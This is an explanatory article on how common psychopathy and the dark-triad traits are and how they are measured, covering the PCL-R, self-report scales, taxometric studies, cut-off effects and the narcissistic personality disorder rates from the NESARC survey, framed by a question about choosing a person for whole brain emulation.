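# How common psychopathy and the dark-triad traits are, in the general population and among the powerful

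## What are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and how are they measured?

Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism are personality traits that share a disregard for other people. Psychologists call them the dark triad, a name Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined in 2002. How common the traits are matters for hiring, criminal justice and politics, and for a proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Some writers in that field suggest scanning a trusted person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, then giving the program great power. This technique, called whole brain emulation, is still hypothetical for people. By 2026 researchers had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, but nobody had emulated a mouse's. Whoever chooses the person to copy could misjudge their character, and the chance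 of copying a callous or exploitative person by mistake depends first on how common such people are. Any estimate of that depends on definitions and instruments, and researchers disagree about both.

### Psychopathy, crime and antisocial personality disorder

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, lack of guilt and manipulation, which psychologists usually measure together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Much of the difficulty in defining and measuring psychopathy comes from this combination. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who gave the modern description in the 1940s, focused mainly on personality. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) summarises his description of the psychopath as someone who lacks nervousness, remorse and shame and cannot love, but who looks normal and is often charming and intelligent. Cleckley did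 not consider crime a core feature. He thought that most criminals were not psychopaths by his definition, and that some psychopaths would never break the law, though they would still lie, use people and drift through life without a plan.

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned this description into a rating scale in 1980. The current version, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is the standard instrument in prisons and forensic hospitals. Hare developed it with prisoners, and as Sanz-García and colleagues point out, it gives more weight to crime and a deviant way of life than Cleckley did. Three of its items cover past offending: juvenile delinquency, revoked parole, and the variety of a person's crimes. The literature therefore uses "psychopathy" in two senses, one centred on a cold personality and the other adding a disorderly and often criminal life. The PCL-R is the best-tested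 instrument, but it measures the second sense, while questions about executives or politicians mostly concern the first.

Antisocial personality disorder is a separate psychiatric diagnosis for adults who persistently violate the rights of others. It requires at least three of seven signs (lawbreaking, deceit, impulsivity, aggression, recklessness, irresponsibility, lack of remorse) and serious conduct problems before the age of 15. Only lack of remorse concerns what the person feels, so a hot-tempered man with a long criminal record can meet the criteria even if he is ashamed of himself afterwards. The requirement for early conduct problems excludes a cold, careful manipulator who had none.

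Psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder overlap considerably in offenders. *Construct Validity of the German Version of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist*, a study of 118 male offenders, reports substantial associations between PCL-R scores and observers' ratings of antisocial personality disorder. *The 'antisocial' person*, a review of the disorder's biology and treatment, describes a study by Warren and colleagues of 137 women in prison that also found differences. Aggressive, impulsive behaviour characterised the women with antisocial personality disorder, while remorselessness, earlier imprisonment and criminality were associated with psychopathy. Deceit and disregard for social norms were associated with both. In this small, all-female sample, psychopathy was tied to criminality at least as strongly as the disorder was, as one would expect when the checklist includes criminal items.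 Figures for antisocial personality disorder therefore cannot be used to count psychopaths, and Sanz-García and colleagues excluded one study from their review for this reason.

### Narcissism, Machiavellianism and the wider family

Narcissism as a trait means self-importance, entitlement and a need for admiration, and everyone has it to some degree. Narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. It requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, which include grandiosity, fantasies of unlimited success, exploiting others and lack of empathy, and the pattern must also cause distress or impair the person's life. The category is loose, since two people with five symptoms each may share only one. Because the diagnosis requires distress or impairment, an extremely narcissistic person who is successful and happy can fall outside it. Rates of NPD are therefore a poor guide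 to how many successful people are very high in the trait, and a high score on a narcissism questionnaire is not a diagnosis of NPD.

Machiavellianism is the tendency to use other people in a cynical, calculated way. Richard Christie and Florence Geis introduced it in 1970 with the Mach-IV, a questionnaire that measures how far people agree with statements in the spirit of Machiavelli's political advice. It has no corresponding diagnosis, and there is no agreed score above which someone counts as Machiavellian.

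In theory, Machiavellianism is easy to distinguish from psychopathy. Machiavellian people plan, wait, control their impulses and protect their reputations, whereas psychopathy as the PCL-R defines it involves impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals. Whether questionnaires can tell the two apart is in dispute. *Assessment of the Dark Triad in the Prison Population* (Suevos-Rodríguez and Burgos-Benavides, 2026) cites earlier work estimating that Machiavellianism and psychopathy items share 80% of their variance. It also cites a study by Vize and colleagues, which found that the two most popular short questionnaires neither match experts' descriptions of Machiavellianism nor separate it from psychopathy. Defenders of the distinction answer that the differences in impulse control and foresight are real and that the scales are at fault. Both sides may well be right. A newer questionnaire,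 based on the standard five-factor model of personality, is supposed to fix the problem, but most existing data come from the older scales. When a study reports that a group is "high in Machiavellianism", it is safer to conclude that the group is high in general antagonism and that its patience and planning have not yet been checked.

Researchers often add a fourth trait, sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, and call the set the dark tetrad. People high in one of the four traits tend to be high in the others. Morten Moshagen and his colleagues have proposed that this is because the traits share a common core, which they call the Dark Factor, or D. They define it as a general tendency to pursue one's own interest at others' expense while holding beliefs that justify doing so. A person high in D may therefore sincerely believe that the others deserved it or that the cause required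 it. D summarizes what the traits share, much as general intelligence summarizes scores on many mental tests, and it leaves out what is particular to each trait. Two people with the same D could be dangerous in quite different ways, one through cruelty and the other through vanity.

### The checklist

A PCL-R assessment takes hours. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files (criminal records, school and work history, reports by others), and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it fits. Totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for classing someone as a psychopath is a score of 30 or more, though some researchers also use 25 to mark what they call subclinical psychopathy.

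Eighteen of the items fall into two groups. The interpersonal-affective group (Factor 1) has eight: glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, and refusal to accept responsibility. The lifestyle-antisocial group (Factor 2) has ten, including boredom, impulsivity, living off others, poor self-control, early behaviour problems and the three items on offending. The other two items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, belong to neither group. Some researchers split the groups further into three or four factors, but Guay, Ruscio and colleagues note in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* (2007) that all these models keep the same two broad components.

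Someone outside prison can be charming, grandiose, deceitful and remorseless and still score below the PCL-R cut-offs of 25 and 30. Full marks on every item in the interpersonal-affective half give 16 points, and full marks on the two items that belong to neither half bring the total to 20. If the same person holds a job, plans ahead, keeps their temper and has never been arrested, the total stays at 20. So even if few people reach the cut-offs, a larger number could have the interpersonal-affective traits and an orderly life, and they are more likely than high scorers to be shortlisted for a position of trust.

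The PCL:SV, a screening version published in 1995, has 12 items and a maximum score of 24. Researchers can use it with ordinary adults because it doesn't require outside files. Sanz-García and colleagues give its common cut-offs as 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical range. The psychopathy cut-off is 75% of the maximum score, the same as a 30 on the full checklist, but the subclinical cut-off is proportionally lower, at 54% compared with 62.5% on the full checklist. Two studies that both report "subclinical psychopathy" may therefore have used different thresholds.

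### The questionnaires

Interviews by trained raters are expensive, and most people outside prison have no file for the raters to read. Nearly all large studies of ordinary adults, students or employees therefore use self-report scales, which are questionnaires in which people rate themselves.

| Instrument | What it measures | Who does the rating | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Psychopathy | Trained rater, from interview and files | 20 |
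| PCL:SV | Psychopathy | Trained rater, from interview | 12 |
| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) | Psychopathy | The person | 26 |
| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP), fourth edition | Psychopathy | The person | 64 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R) | Psychopathy | The person | 154 |
| Mach-IV | Machiavellianism | The person | 20 |
| Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) | Trait narcissism | The person | 40 |
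| Dirty Dozen | Dark triad | The person | 12 |
| Short Dark Triad | Dark triad | The person | 27 |
| Short Dark Tetrad | Dark triad and sadism | The person | 28 |

The three psychopathy questionnaires are based on different ideas of psychopathy. Paulhus and his colleagues built the SRP to follow the structure of the PCL-R. Levenson and colleagues designed the LSRP to separate "primary" psychopathy, which is selfish and callous, from "secondary" psychopathy, which is impulsive and troubled. The PPI-R, by Scott Lilienfeld and Michelle Widows, avoids questions about crime and includes a component called fearless dominance, a mixture of social boldness and calm under stress. Critics doubt that fearless dominance is part of psychopathy, because it is only weakly linked to the antisocial behaviour usually associated with the term. The same dispute arises when people claim that successful leaders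 are psychopathic, because boldness is the component on which those leaders would most plausibly score high.

The questionnaires are designed so differently that their results agree only in part. In *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) give correlations between total scores ranging from 0.19 to 0.79. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance they have in common, so at the bottom of the range two psychopathy scales share less than 4% of their variance.

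The short dark-triad scales are quick to complete but lose detail. The Dirty Dozen has four items for each trait and the Short Dark Triad has nine, and both give each trait a single score, although psychopathy and narcissism have several parts. Suevos-Rodríguez and Burgos-Benavides pooled 12 studies of prisoners and found the scales acceptably consistent, meaning that people who agree with one item of a subscale tend to agree with the rest. This is reassuring about random error in the scores, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Machiavellianism, because a scale can consistently measure the wrong thing.

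### How far questionnaires and interviews agree

Self-report questionnaires are cheaper than a PCL-R interview but a poor substitute for it. Eisenbarth and colleagues put the correlations between self-report scales and PCL total scores at 0.29 to 0.44, which means they share 8% to 19% of their variance. The correlations are higher for the lifestyle-antisocial half, at 0.38 to 0.68, but some of the work they cite finds less than 3% shared variance for the interpersonal-affective half. Most of these comparisons come from prisons, where case files are available. People can apparently report that they are impulsive and have been in trouble, but their reports of how callous or manipulative they are agree little with a trained rater's assessment. Those interpersonal-affective traits matter most for judging someone with a clean record.

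The German study of 118 offenders did find substantial associations between the PCL-R and self-reported traits, so the agreement varies with the scale and the sample. When the two disagree, the rater may be wrong, because someone who sees a person for an afternoon may miss things that the person knows about themselves. The scales may also measure different concepts.

One way to test whether interviews and questionnaires measure the same trait is to check whether their scores predict the same outcome. Eisenbarth and colleagues tried this with laboratory tests of emotion, such as recognising emotional faces, on which psychopathic people are supposed to do badly. Only two of the 80 eligible articles reported both an interview score and a questionnaire score, but after writing to the researchers behind the other 78, the team had eight studies. The results for the two methods did not differ, but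 neither method predicted performance on the tests, with average correlations of −0.03 for interviews and 0.03 for questionnaires. The similar results therefore do not show that the two methods measure the same trait.

People who report more psychopathic traits on questionnaires also tend to admit to slightly more ordinary faults, although people high in psychopathy might be expected to lie more. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) pooled 45 studies that paired a psychopathy questionnaire with a scale for "faking good" (claiming implausible virtues). The correlation between the two was −0.11 for total psychopathy scores and −0.16 for the impulsive-antisocial part.

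The correlation that the studies found cannot separate honest people from good liars, because a successful faker would deny psychopathic traits and also claim virtues, which would push the correlation in the same direction. Eisenbarth and colleagues also cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits are better than others at falsifying their scores when they try to make a good impression, and suggest that distortion may be worse when the stakes are high. People have little reason to fake their answers in an anonymous survey but strong reason to do so when they are being considered for a powerful post, so answers that are good enough for estimating a population rate could be close to useless for vetting one candidate.

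### A matter of degree

Calling people "psychopaths" suggests that they form a separate group, as people with a certain genetic disease do. Psychologists call such a natural class a taxon, and they use a family of statistical methods, taxometrics, to detect one. In one common procedure, researchers choose three signs of the supposed condition, such as callousness, deceit and impulsivity. They rank people by the first sign, divide the ranking into slices, and measure how strongly the other two signs are related within each slice. If the class exists, nearly everyone in the bottom slices is outside it and nearly everyone in the top slices is inside it, so the two signs should be almost unrelated there. The middle slices contain both members and non-members, so the relation should peak there. If there is only a continuous trait, there is no such peak.

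Real data are harder to interpret because a trait on which most people score low can produce a curve that rises at one end, as a small class would. Researchers therefore simulate two data sets with the same general properties as the real one, one with a class and one without, and compare the real curve with the curve from each.

Guay and colleagues applied this method to PCL-R ratings of 4,865 men in North American prisons. Nineteen per cent of them, 927 men, scored 30 or more, so if the cut-off marked a real class, the sample included plenty of its members. The analysis found no such class, either for the checklist as a whole or for its two halves separately. The result carries some extra weight because Hare, who devised the cut-off, was a co-author.

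Some earlier studies had found a distinct class. Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported one in 1994 among 653 mentally disordered offenders, though only for the antisocial half of psychopathy. Guay and colleagues object that the raters in that study worked only from files, which emphasise dramatic crimes over information about feelings, and that the researchers had no simulated data for comparison. They also object that Vasey and colleagues, who reported a class in a study of 386 children and adolescents, had added 60 young offenders to a largely ordinary school sample to improve their chances of finding one. Mixing two very different groups can create a gap that looks like evidence of a class. Guay and colleagues are on the opposing side of this debate, but a different team had already checked the 1994 result on new data in 2006. *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, by Edens, Marcus and colleagues,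 examined 876 men from prisons and court-ordered drug treatment, using among other things the same combination of items as Harris and his co-authors, and found no compelling sign of a class. *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, by Marcus, John and Edens, had reached the same conclusion with a self-report scale in 309 inmates, so the result does not depend on the PCL-R. *Is Antisocial Personality Disorder Continuous or Categorical?*, by Marcus, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2006), found that antisocial personality disorder also looks continuous.

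Like psychopathy, most psychological differences appear to be continuous. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) collected 317 taxometric findings in *Dimensions over categories*, and those in favour of a continuum outnumbered those in favour of a class five to one. Studies that used the comparison with simulated data were nearly five times as likely to find a continuum as studies that did not, which suggests that many of the classes reported earlier were artefacts. Six conditions, including autism and problem gambling, remained plausible classes, but none was a dark trait. The collection includes a 2017 analysis by Beller and Bosse that found Machiavellianism to be continuous too. The PCL-R evidence comes from offenders, so it would have missed a class confined to people who never go to prison, though nobody has given a good reason to expect one.

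### What a cut-off does to a prevalence figure

If the trait is continuous, its measured prevalence depends partly on where researchers choose to set the cut-off. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, of the average. A cut-off 2 standard deviations above the average would classify 2.3% of people as psychopaths. Lowering it to 1.5 would classify 6.7%, almost three times as many, without any change in people's personalities.

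| Cut-off above the average | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% |

Scores in the general population probably don't follow a bell curve this closely, with most people bunched near the bottom and a long tail above them. The exact percentages will therefore differ from scale to scale, but they will still be sensitive to where the cutoff is set. Many people also score just below the cutoff. On the bell curve, 4.4% of people fall between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean, nearly twice as many as fall above 2. A screening rule that excludes everyone above 2 standard deviations still lets through a larger group who are only slightly less callous than those it catches.

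Using a cutoff on the same curve also exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose members of a profession score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than everyone else, a modest difference that would be hard to notice in conversation. A cutoff 2 standard deviations above the general average is only 1.5 above theirs, so 6.7% of them exceed it. A newspaper could truthfully report that psychopathy is three times as common in the profession, even though most of its members are unremarkable.

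Instruments also agree only weakly with one another, so two studies can find the same prevalence while identifying mostly different people as psychopaths. Suppose a questionnaire and an interview correlate at 0.4, which is towards the upper end of the range that Eisenbarth and colleagues give. If both scores follow the bell curve and each cut-off is 2 standard deviations above the mean, both instruments will give a prevalence of 2.3%. But only about one in eight of the people above the cut-off on the questionnaire will also be above it on the interview. More often, the prevalence estimates differ too. Sanz-García and colleagues arrive at 4.5% of the general population when they pool every instrument, and at 1.2% when they include only the PCL-R.

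## How common is psychopathy in the general population?

The figures of 4.5% and 1.2% come from the same 15 studies. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* pooled their results statistically in a meta-analysis, the first on the subject that its researchers knew of. Their search in June 2021 found 147 publications, but most dealt with offenders, patients or children, or contained no new data. Of the remaining 40, 23 had tested ordinary adults but had not calculated how many were psychopaths. One of the 23 was a survey of 33,016 people in 58 countries, nearly three times as many as in all the included studies combined. The researchers excluded it because it gave the share of people who scored high on each component of psychopathy, but no rule for how many high scores make someone a psychopath.

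### A pool of unlike groups

The 15 studies covered 16 samples, with a total of 11,497 people. The share of psychopaths in a sample ranged from 0 to 21%. The pooled estimate was 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%.

Samples of a few hundred people will always differ somewhat by luck. To check whether luck could explain a range this wide, meta-analysts calculate a statistic called Q. They take the distance between each sample's result and the pooled result, square it, give more weight to the more precise samples, and add everything up. If all 16 samples came from populations with the same true rate, Q would be around 15, one less than the number of samples. Its actual value was 575. A second statistic, I², expresses the excess as a share of the total:

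I² = (Q − 15) / Q = (575 − 15) / 575 ≈ 97.4%

Almost all of the variation among the results therefore comes from real differences between the studies, in either the people or the methods, which statisticians call heterogeneity. When heterogeneity is this high, the pooled figure is an average across different populations or methods. The confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about that average, not the rate in any particular town or profession.

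The pooled sample is 41% students, 53% community residents and 6% staff of a few organisations, a mix that doesn't match any country's population. One more large study of students would probably have raised the estimate, even if psychopathy had become no more common. The samples come from only seven countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal), so most of the world is missing. And 12 of the 15 studies recruited whoever was conveniently available, according to a follow-up paper by three of the same four authors.

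Splitting the pool gives very different rates:

| Part of the pool | Pooled prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Studies using the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Studies using anything else | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community residents | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

Prevalence was higher still in the three samples from organisations, at 12.9%, but they include only 668 people. Prevalence did not differ detectably by country, though 16 samples are enough to detect only a large difference.

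### Fifteen ways to decide who is a psychopath

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the rules researchers used to classify people as psychopathic. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* lists these rules for each study. Four studies used the PCL-R or its screening version with the standard cut-offs (five according to the paper's text, but four in its table). Three others set the cut-off at 2 standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire. One set it at 1.5, which fixes the reference population's rate at 6.7% in advance if scores follow a bell curve.

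Two studies of students, by Levenson and colleagues and by Love and Holder, used another rule. The Levenson questionnaire has 16 items on primary psychopathy, the selfish and callous kind, each answered on a four-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". Both studies counted students as psychopathic if they agreed, even somewhat, with at least half of the items. Love and Holder classified 12% of 427 Canadian students as psychopathic this way. A student could meet this threshold by mildly endorsing eight cynical statements, which falls far short of the psychopathy Cleckley described in his patients.

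Three more studies used a computer program to group people with similar scores, then labelled the highest-scoring group psychopathic. If psychopathy is continuous, as the taxometric research indicates, no natural boundary separates these groups. The program can still produce them, but their size depends on the sample and the settings. Hagnell and colleagues, in the oldest community study in the pool, reported a rate of about 6%. They relied on a psychiatrist who had interviewed 2,036 residents of a Swedish town in 1972, and gave no data on whether a second psychiatrist would have agreed.

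The meta-analysis lists as limitations the small number of studies, the large differences between them, and the lack of an agreed definition of psychopathy. It identifies three of the studies, including Hagnell's, as using methods that are especially open to criticism. It also notes that with so few studies, it was hardly possible to examine one factor while holding the others constant.

### Students, men and women

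That last limitation matters most for the comparison between students and everyone else. All seven student samples filled in questionnaires, whereas a clinician or trained rater interviewed four of the six community samples. The gap between 8.1% and 1.9% therefore partly reflects the difference between questionnaires and interviews. In a statistical model that included both factors, sample type still mattered, and the effect of instrument type narrowly missed statistical significance. But no student in the pool had a checklist interview, so the model's estimate of what one would have shown is an extrapolation.

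Some of the difference may still be real. Psychopathic traits decline with age, and the students were mostly in their twenties. Sanz-García and her co-authors suggest that field of study contributes, and cite a study by Hassall and colleagues in which business students scored higher than psychology students on all four components of a psychopathy questionnaire. Hassall and colleagues didn't report how many students in either group scored over a cut-off, so their results cannot explain the 8.1%.

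The figures for men and women come from only 13 single-sex groups. Half of the studies that supplied both a male and a female group tested students on questionnaires, and another was Hagnell's, so 7.9% is too high to use as the rate for men in general. The male-to-female ratio, about 2.7 to 1, is more informative than either rate, and prison data also show a higher rate in men. The community studies with the lowest rates did not find this difference, but they found so few psychopaths of either sex that they could have missed a real one. Psychopathy by these definitions is probably more common in men, but nobody has established how much more common.

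### Surveys that used the checklist

The best single survey of a general population is British, and Jeremy Coid and his colleagues reported it in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009). They noted that nobody had previously surveyed a representative sample of the public for psychopathy with a standardised instrument. Their survey had two phases. In surveys of this kind, researchers first ask a large random sample of households a short set of questions. They then interview a smaller group at length, usually with extra people whose first answers suggested a problem, and weight the results so that those people count only in proportion to their share of the population. This avoids the thousands of long interviews that a rare condition would otherwise require.

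The second phase used the PCL:SV to assess 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland. At a score of 13, the lenient, subclinical cut-off, the weighted prevalence was 0.6%, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. Writers often quote this figure as the British rate of psychopathy, without mentioning that the rate drops to about 0.1% at a cut-off of 18.

Craig Neumann and Robert Hare had published similar results the year before for an American community sample of 514 adults aged 18 to 40, nearly two thirds of them women. About 1.2% scored 13 or more, and 0.2% scored 18 or more. The sample was younger than the British one, which could explain some of the difference, but the numbers are so small that the whole difference could be due to chance.

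A third study, by Robitaille and colleagues, applied the full PCL-R to 224 Canadian men aged 33 and found that 0.9% scored 30 or higher. The researchers had excluded men with antisocial or borderline personality disorder, which removed many of the likeliest high scorers. On the other hand, the sample was all male, which would tend to raise the rate.

These three studies, plus one of managers, make up the meta-analysis's figure of 1.2% for the PCL-R family. The follow-up paper, by Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, dropped the managers, kept to the strict cut-offs and got a weighted average of 0.27%. (One passage of the paper swaps the British and American rates, but a later passage has them the right way round.)

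| Study | People | Who counted as a psychopath | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coid and colleagues | 638 British residents | 18 or more out of 24 on the PCL:SV | 0.1% |
| Neumann and Hare | 514 American adults | 18 or more out of 24 on the PCL:SV | 0.2% |
| Robitaille and colleagues | 224 Canadian men | 30 or more out of 40 on the PCL-R | 0.9% |
| Hagnell and colleagues | 2,036 Swedish residents | A psychiatrist's judgement | about 6% |
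| Love and Holder | 427 Canadian students | Agreement with at least 8 of 16 items | 12% |

The strict rates are imprecise because they rest on very few people. In Neumann and Hare's American sample of 514, the 0.2% rate represents one person, so one more high scorer would have doubled it. In the Canadian sample, the 0.9% rate represents two people. The strict estimate of 0.27% rests on about four people, so it can establish only that scores this high are rare outside prison.

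### The Spanish follow-up

In the 2022 paper, Sanz-García and colleagues also present new data and try to work around the disagreement over definitions. They translated six definitions of psychopathy, based on the PCL-R, the PPI-R and other models, into the terms of the Big Five, the standard description of personality in five broad dimensions. The questionnaire they used divides these dimensions into 30 narrower traits, such as altruism, modesty and deliberation. They picked 12 of these traits for the PCL-R. A person counted as a clinical psychopath if they were at least 1 standard deviation from the average, in the psychopathic direction, on 9 of the 12, including at least one from each of Hare's four components of psychopathy. For subclinical psychopathy, 7 of the 12 were enough.

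In a study of 682 Spanish adults, the prevalence of clinical psychopathy ranged from 0 to 1.0% depending on the definition, and averaged 0.55%. Subclinical psychopathy ranged from 0.3% to 4.2% and averaged 1.65%. Men and women did not differ. The researchers concluded that "alarmist claims" about psychopaths in everyday life deserve doubt, and criticised earlier studies for using cut-offs that guarantee a high rate.

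The criticism is fair, but the Spanish definitions almost guarantee a low rate. On a bell curve, about 16% of people score at least 1 standard deviation from the mean in the chosen direction on any given trait. If the 12 traits were unrelated, only about one person in 100,000 would score that far out on at least nine. The actual rate for the PCL-R definition, 0.4%, is far higher because the traits are related. People who are low in altruism, for example, also tend to be low in modesty. But lowering the requirement from nine traits to seven raises the rate to 1.9%. The nine-trait requirement is based on the 75% rule behind the PCL-R cut-off, and nobody has shown that this is the right cut-off for a Big Five questionnaire.

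The sample may also underrepresent psychopathic people, because psychology students recruited their own relatives and friends between 2002 and 2004, and a callous or exploitative person may be less likely to do a student a favour. The agreement between the Spanish rates and the British and American ones is therefore encouraging, but it is not independent proof. All these rates count only the few people who show most of the features of psychopathy at once.

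Some newer studies of psychopathy in the community recruit high scorers without estimating how common they are. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (2025) examined how generosity declines with social distance, and everyone in its high-psychopathy group scored above the 95th percentile of a questionnaire's norms. This threshold is useful for finding participants, but it can't be used to estimate prevalence because, by definition, 5% of any reference group scores above its 95th percentile.

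### Where the 1% comes from

Popular books and news stories often say that 1% of the population are psychopaths. The figure began as an expert's estimate. Hare was already using it in the 1990s, before the British team published what they believed was the first representative survey with a standardised instrument.

Another way to reach a similar number is to start from the rate of antisocial personality disorder. If 3% of men have the disorder and a quarter of those men are also psychopaths, then 0.75% of men are psychopaths by this method. The rate for the whole population would be lower, since fewer women are psychopaths. The figure of a quarter is an assumption, and the method leaves out every psychopath who doesn't meet the criteria for the disorder.

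Hare's estimate of 1% is a reasonable round number for people at or above the lenient cut-off. On the existing evidence, it is several times too high as a rate of full psychopathy by the PCL-R's own standard. Two later figures of 1.2% agree with each other and with Hare's estimate partly by coincidence. Neumann and Hare's figure is a rate at the lenient cut-off, while the meta-analysis's figure for the PCL-R family is an average across British residents, young Americans, managers, and Canadian men without certain personality disorders.

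### Prisons

The PCL-R manual gives psychopathy rates of 15.7% for male and 10.3% for female prisoners in North America, at the usual cut-off of 30. The rate for men is about 13 times the meta-analysis's 1.2% for the general population, and nearly 60 times the stricter estimate of 0.27%.

Part of this gap comes from how the PCL-R is scored. Its three items on past offending can give a man 6 points before the rater considers his character. Few people outside prison score anything on these items. Someone with the same temperament and a clean record needs 6 more points from the other items to reach the same total.

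Prison rates also vary widely. The first edition of the manual, from 1991, gave a rate of 25% for 1,200 men in Canadian prisons. The 15.7% comes from the second edition's larger sample of 5,408 men. Guay and colleagues' 19% comes from the same sample without the men who had missing scores, yet it implies a larger number of psychopaths than 15.7% of the full sample. The published sources don't explain the discrepancy. A review found a rate of 27.8% among homicide offenders, but *Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* reports only 7.49% among 590 people in that system.

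European offenders score lower than North American ones. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* mentions a recommended cut-off of 25 for international use, which 26% of a German forensic sample reached. European offenders may be less psychopathic, or the items may describe the North American form of the trait better. If the second explanation is right, the British household rate could also be a slight underestimate.

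Household surveys leave out prisoners, who make up somewhat under 1% of American adults. Even if 15.7% of prisoners are psychopaths, including them would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the national rate. This is negligible compared with the 4.5% estimate, although it is large relative to the strict estimate. On any but the strictest definition, most people with strong psychopathic traits are not in prison.

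### Errors in both directions

The checklists probably undercount psychopaths, because people with orderly lives score below the cut-offs on both the screening version and the full PCL-R. On the screening version, full marks on the six items about interpersonal style and emotion give 12 points, one short of even the lenient cut-off. The British survey could therefore have recorded a charming, deceitful and remorseless person as not psychopathic if their life was otherwise orderly.

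The community interviews also lacked a safeguard that prison assessments have. A prison rater can check an inmate's account against his file and score him for lying if the two don't match. Without a file, a rater using the PCL:SV depends mainly on the person's own account and manner. People who lie fluently or refuse to take part in surveys would lower the measured rate, though nobody knows by how much.

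Questionnaires can understate or overstate how common psychopathy is. Faking lowers the measured rate, although people have little reason to fake their answers in an anonymous survey. Loose cut-offs and careless answers raise it. In *Social exclusion evokes different psychophysiological responses*, about 15% of the 1,612 people who volunteered for an online screening gave answers so inconsistent that the researchers excluded them. When a trait is rare, careless answers produce more false positives than false negatives. Love and Holder counted anyone who agreed with at least 8 of 16 items as a psychopath. A person who answers at random has a 50% chance of agreeing with each item, and so a 60% chance of qualifying. If 5% of a sample answered this way, they would add 3 percentage points to its rate, which is more than the entire rate in any of the checklist surveys.

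Researchers can more easily show that questionnaires overcount psychopathy than that checklists undercount it. The rules behind the highest rates are known, and most have not been validated, whereas the people a checklist misses are hard to find. This is a reason to trust the low figures as estimates of how many people have the full pattern of cold personality and disorderly behaviour, but they probably don't include everyone a cautious employer or voter would worry about.

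A defensible estimate of the rate of psychopathy among adults in private households in Western countries is about 0.5% to 2%. The lower end is close to the British rate at the lenient cut-off, and the upper end is close to the Spanish clinical and subclinical rates added together. This estimate depends on the assumptions that psychopathy includes at least some impulsive and antisocial behaviour, that participants did not deceive their interviewers on a large scale, and that they resembled the people who refused to take part. The rate is probably towards the upper end for men and the lower end for women. With strict cut-offs, the overall rate falls to between 0.1% and 0.5%, based on a handful of high scorers.

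None of these surveys tried to count people who are callous and manipulative but otherwise lead orderly lives. Figures of 2% to 5% are plausible for this wider group, but they only reflect a choice of cut-off between about 1.6 and 2 standard deviations above the average.

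## How common are narcissism and Machiavellianism?

The best-known American survey of narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) has produced two prevalence rates, 6.2% and 1.0%, from the same interviews. The two analyses differed only in how much trouble a person's symptoms must have caused.

### One survey, two rates

The survey is the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC). In its second wave, in 2004 and 2005, interviewers questioned 34,653 American adults face to face about disorders including NPD. Some later accounts give the sample as 43,093, but that is the size of the first wave, in 2001 and 2002. *Co-Occurrence of 12-Month Alcohol and Drug Use Disorders and Personality Disorders* (Grant, Stinson and colleagues, 2006) used data from the first wave, which covered only seven of the ten personality disorders and did not include NPD.

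NESARC's researchers counted a person as having NPD if they reported at least five of the nine symptoms and at least one of those symptoms had caused problems in their social life or at work. By this rule, 6.2% of adults had had the disorder at some time (7.7% of men and 4.8% of women). In 2010 Timothy Trull and his colleagues reanalysed the answers. They still required five symptoms but counted only those that had each caused distress or impairment, and the rate fell to 1.0%. The same change cut the estimated share of Americans with any personality disorder from 21.5% to 9.1%.

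A simple calculation shows why the rule matters so much. If someone has exactly five symptoms, and each independently has an even chance of having caused trouble, the chance that at least one did is 31 in 32 (97%), and the chance that all five did is 1 in 32 (3%). That is a 31-fold gap. The real gap is only about sixfold, presumably because some people have more than five symptoms and because someone who has lost a job through arrogance has often had trouble from their other symptoms too.

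The psychiatric manual doesn't settle which rule is right, because it requires the pattern as a whole to cause significant distress or impairment without specifying how many of the symptoms must contribute. The better argument for the strict rule is that its estimate of 1.0% agrees with other surveys. The National Comorbidity Survey Replication, which screened 5,692 Americans and calibrated the answers against clinical interviews, put the combined rate of antisocial, borderline, histrionic and narcissistic disorders at 1.5%. A rate of 6.2% for narcissistic disorder alone is incompatible with that total.

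Both rules leave out people who have five or more symptoms but have never suffered because of them. Counting these people would push the rate above 6.2%, so both figures are too low for an employer or a voter worried about them, and 1.0% is far too low.

### Later reviews

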